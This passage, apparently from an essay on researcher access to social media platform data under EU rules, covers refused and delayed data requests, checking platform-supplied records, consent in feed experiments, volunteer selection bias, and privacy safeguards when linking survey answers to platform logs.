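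At least one team has been refused data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe requesting TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the first possible day, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority, and they had given too little justification for the data and dates they wanted. They accept much of the blame. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, though a small team may not have that help.

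Access to public data has also been slow. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, and accepted X's plan to improve in July 2026. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last*, Samuel (2026) reports that X had not granted direct access to any researcher in a tracker of applications. X has six months to carry out the plan before an independent audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

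Approval doesn't guarantee that the data are accurate, since platforms supply the records themselves. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* quotes a Commission official who says researchers will need to check the data against other sources. If a few hundred volunteers saved their feeds with a browser extension, researchers could compare those feeds with the platform's record of what it had shown the volunteers.

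### Consent and volunteers

Unannounced experiments avoid demand effects, but people can't choose whether to take part. Facebook altered users' feeds for its emotion study and treated their acceptance of its general terms as consent. After public criticism, the journal that published the study printed an expression of concern about whether Facebook had obtained informed consent and let people opt out.

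Twitter's lawyers decided that its comparison of algorithmic and chronological feeds needed no further consent, because the company had created the groups to improve its algorithm and not for research. This distinction may be legally valid, but the company's purpose doesn't change what users see in their feeds. In their 2024 brief, Knott and colleagues call explicit consent vital for tests that outside researchers start, and note that participants in the 2020 Facebook experiment gave it.

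Explicit consent removes one advantage that the 2022 report claimed for companies' tests, that they avoid selection bias because they can include any user. The report warns that people who are more susceptible to radicalisation may be less willing to share their data. Suppose a feed shifts one user in ten by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest, for an average effect of 0.03. If the affected users are half as likely as the rest to volunteer, the average effect among volunteers is about 0.016. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because both groups still consist of volunteers.

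A company that surveys its users has the same problem, because even if it assigns all their feeds without asking, it can't make everyone answer. It can at least check how far the people who answered differ from the rest in their logged behaviour, which an outside team usually can't do.

Researchers can get consent by telling participants that their feeds may change, without saying how, and explaining the details afterwards. Most participants in the ten-day extension experiment on X noticed nothing, so people can agree to take part and still have little idea which group they are in.

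### Linking answers to logs

To find out whether beliefs change along with exposure, researchers have to link each person's survey answers to their log. The combined file might show a named person's views on immigration, the videos they watched late at night and the accounts they follow. Removing the name may not make the file anonymous, because few people follow exactly the same accounts.

EU data protection law gives extra protection to data on political opinions. Researchers who request such data under Article 40 must state a legal basis for using it and show that they have assessed the risks. The regulator can require them to analyse the data in a secure processing environment, without taking a copy away.

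Knott and colleagues argue that A/B tests protect privacy because they report only averages over large groups, but someone still has to handle the individual records to calculate those averages. One way to limit the risk is for the university to keep the survey answers and the platform to keep the logs. Each replaces names with random codes and gives its file to an independent body, which joins the files and lets researchers export only group results. The platform never learns how its users answered, which may also make people more willing to answer honestly.

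Volunteers can consent only for themselves, but a record of someone's feed also contains posts by friends who may not know about the study. Researchers can reduce this intrusion by having software label each post as it arrives, for instance as political or hostile, and storing only the labels. Nobody can then check the labels against the posts, so researchers may need to keep a small sample of the text.
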